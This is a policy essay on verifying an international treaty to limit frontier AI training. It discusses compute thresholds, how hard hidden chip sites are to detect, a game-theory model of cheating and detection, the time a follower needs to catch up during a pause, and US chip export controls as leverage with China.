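Ansari finds that the tools a treaty most needs are the least mature, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty soon. Governments could begin with inspections, chip registers and interviews, and add better records later.

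### A draft treaty and its thresholds

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one of the most detailed draft treaties in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers human extinction a serious risk of superintelligence (as AI researchers use the word, not as Trump does). Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and be the first members of its governing council.

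The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. These limits are strict enough to ban a new training run as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models.

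The draft would also restrict research. Better methods have cut the number of computing operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a limit would have to fall to one-ninth of its original level after two years to hold back the same abilities. Investigators would check the research ban by interviewing the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

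Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspectors would see some secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They also say the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and propose starting with smaller confidence-building steps.

Detecting breaches of the thresholds would be a serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with three other proposals. One would ban training above 10²⁵ operations, and the other two would ban it above 10²⁷. The table below roughly estimates how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming that an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed.

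| H100s at the hidden site | Would satellites find it? | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 8 months | 6 years | Over 600 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 3 weeks | 8 months | Over 60 years |
| 10,000 | Probably, unless the owner conceals it | 2 days | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 100,000 | Very likely, though concealment is possible | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

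A site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the strictest limit within a month, and satellites would probably miss it. A limit of 10²⁷ would be far easier to police but would allow training runs a thousand times larger. The draft relies on chip registers and informants to find sites that satellites miss. It would ban even a site with 17 chips, so that investigators would not have to prove how the chips had been used.

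Some critics doubt that controlling chips will remain a good way to limit AI. The internet scholar Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites, argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, and that governing it through computing power would require controlling all such computing. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. These models are small by frontier standards, but the technique could make large data centres less necessary.

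How the treaty would end is another weak point. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once there was, for example, a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence worked, but they leave the details open. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Governments may refuse to let a panel of experts decide when they can resume development. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

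### An illustrative game between two states

Even good inspections won't preserve an agreement if cheating is attractive enough. A simple game in which two states each choose to restrain their AI development or to race shows how inspections and the incentive to cheat are connected. The numbers below measure how much a state values each outcome. They are illustrative and not estimated from real governments.

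| | The other state restrains itself | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| A state that restrains itself gets | 3 | 0 |
| A state that races gets | 5 | 1 |

Suppose both sides have agreed to restraint and one considers cheating. If the other doesn't notice, the cheater races alone and gets 5. If the other notices, both race and the cheater gets 1. If the probability of detection is *p*, the cheater's expected payoff is 5(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 5 − 4*p*. Restraint is worth 3, so keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 5 − 4*p* ≤ 3, that is, when *p* is at least 0.5.

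| Version of the game | Racing alone | Mutual race | Left behind | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Larger prize | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| More dangerous race | 5 | −5 | −6 | 0.2 |

If racing alone is worth 11, the condition becomes 11 − 10*p* ≤ 3, and inspectors must catch at least four cheats in five. If instead a mutual race is so dangerous that it is worth −5, the condition is 5 − 10*p* ≤ 3. A one-in-five chance of detection is then enough, because a state caught cheating sets off a race that is disastrous for it too.

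However, two states can remain stuck in a race even when it is that dangerous. A state that expects its rival to race gets −5 by racing and −6 by stopping alone, so it keeps racing, and its rival reasons the same way. Better detection does not help here, because neither state has promised anything or is hiding anything. Each needs a reason to believe that the other will stop at the same time, and diplomacy would have to provide it. A state would stop regardless of what its rival did only if it thought a mutual race was worse than being left behind.

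False alarms make agreements harder to keep. If mistaken accusations have a one in five chance of ending an agreement that both states are honouring, restraint is worth 2.6 instead of 3, and the chance of detection needed in the first version rises from 0.5 to 0.6. An inspectorate that accused states on weak evidence could therefore do harm even if it caught more cheats.

Combining verification methods can greatly increase the chance of catching a violation. If three methods each have a 30% chance of catching it and fail independently, there is about a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. That would be enough in the first version of the game but not in the version with the larger prize. Six such methods would have an 88% chance. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, but a government that buries its data centre will probably also choose its staff carefully,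 so several methods could fail together and the real gain would be smaller.

Much of the dispute about AI agreements concerns the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state's security depends on its own capability minus a share of its rival's. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) instead calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer restraint if it were confident that the other would do the same. In the game above, racing alone would then be worth less than 3, perhaps because the winner might lose control of the superintelligence. Fairly weak verification could then be enough, since it would only have to reassure states that already wanted to comply.

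A state could also break an agreement openly. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask which kind of agreement would give the least advantage to the first state that leaves. If inspectors only watch the chips, a government can expel them and start a banned training run at once. Chips that physically blocked such a run would delay the government, but few governments would want hardware that foreigners could help to switch off.

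### How much time a country has to respond

The game assumes that a state detects cheating early enough to respond. Gan (2026) examines that assumption in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a model of two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to pause frontier development. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumes development, the faster it can move.

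At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need less than six. The leader must monitor more closely as this time shrinks, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile.

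Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the results depend on assumed national payoffs. The model also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets inspectors might learn. It is still useful for showing that a pause in training becomes harder to protect if both countries keep adding chips, so a long pause would probably need limits on new computing power as well.

### The American lead and the two governments' views of the danger

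The United States is ahead of China in AI, and its lead is larger in hardware than in models. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead, and Scher and colleagues thought that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported. He has an interest in making American policy look successful, but the Scientific Panel's figures on computing power also suggest that China trails in hardware.

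If the American lead is a few months, it could disappear during a badly monitored pause, which is a reason for Washington to refuse one. But the hardware gap makes a pause safer for the United States, because a Chinese laboratory with fewer chips would take longer to catch up by secretly breaking it. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

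The two presidents' public statements suggest that they see a large prize in AI and a moderate danger. Trump talks about winning and manageable risks, while Xi warns about human control but also plans for rapid adoption. If they mean what they say, their payoffs are closer to the version of the game that needs 0.8 than to the one that needs 0.2. Scher and colleagues put far more weight on the danger, so they could accept inspections that the White House would consider it reckless to rely on.

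A serious accident could make an agreement possible sooner than better inspection technology could. If both leaders came to think that a race might destroy their own countries, they could accept an agreement even if violations were much harder to detect. They would have to reach that view at about the same time, though, because a government that feared the race would still worry about being left behind by one that didn't.

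### Chip controls as leverage and grievance

The United States already restricts chip sales to restrain Chinese AI, without China's consent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed this policy for some chips, replacing a presumption that it would refuse sales to China with case-by-case review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of those to customers in the United States, and required buyers to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remains the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy. Bessent said they had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own.

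Chinese companies could also rent better chips in other countries. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department changed that with its rule of 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power.

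That amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the same assumptions as the table of hidden sites, they would need about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty. The rule can also cover chips already in place if a data centre later starts to sell such access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for US-based companies that meet reporting requirements.

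The rule gives Washington some practice in verification. Suppliers must obtain records identifying a data centre's customers and those customers' owners, information that a treaty's inspectors would also want. But the rule concerns only customers from China and other restricted countries, so Beijing has no reason to see it as neutral monitoring.

It also followed signs that chips were getting past the older controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers, has come under suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). If the suspicion is correct, the US government lost track of chips it was trying to control, despite its strong legal powers over the seller. An international register would face the same problem and have less authority to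 deal with it.

The export controls give the United States leverage because it can relax them in stages. The department will review applications under the new rule case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so it could in principle favour Chinese companies that admitted inspectors. Neither government has proposed such an exchange. Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the best, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This weakened the American position slightly, because China has less reason to admit inspectors in return for chips it expects to get by waiting.

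The controls make talks harder because China resents them. Its commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. China also has leverage, because it had only suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to expire later in November, The Straits Times reported.

The controls may also undermine verification in the long run. Ansari cites a game-theory study which found that very strict controls can speed up the rival's own innovation. A register based on TSMC and its suppliers would not cover chips from new Chinese factories unless China agreed to include them. The United States therefore has a reason to trade some of its leverage for inspections while China still wants American chips.

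The terms would need care because the extra chips would also help a Chinese laboratory catch up faster if it cheated. Washington could begin with a small shipment to one civilian data centre, with inspectors present from the day the chips arrived, and sell more only if the inspections worked. The exchange would be worthwhile for the United States only if the improvement in detection outweighed the loss of response time caused by the extra chips.
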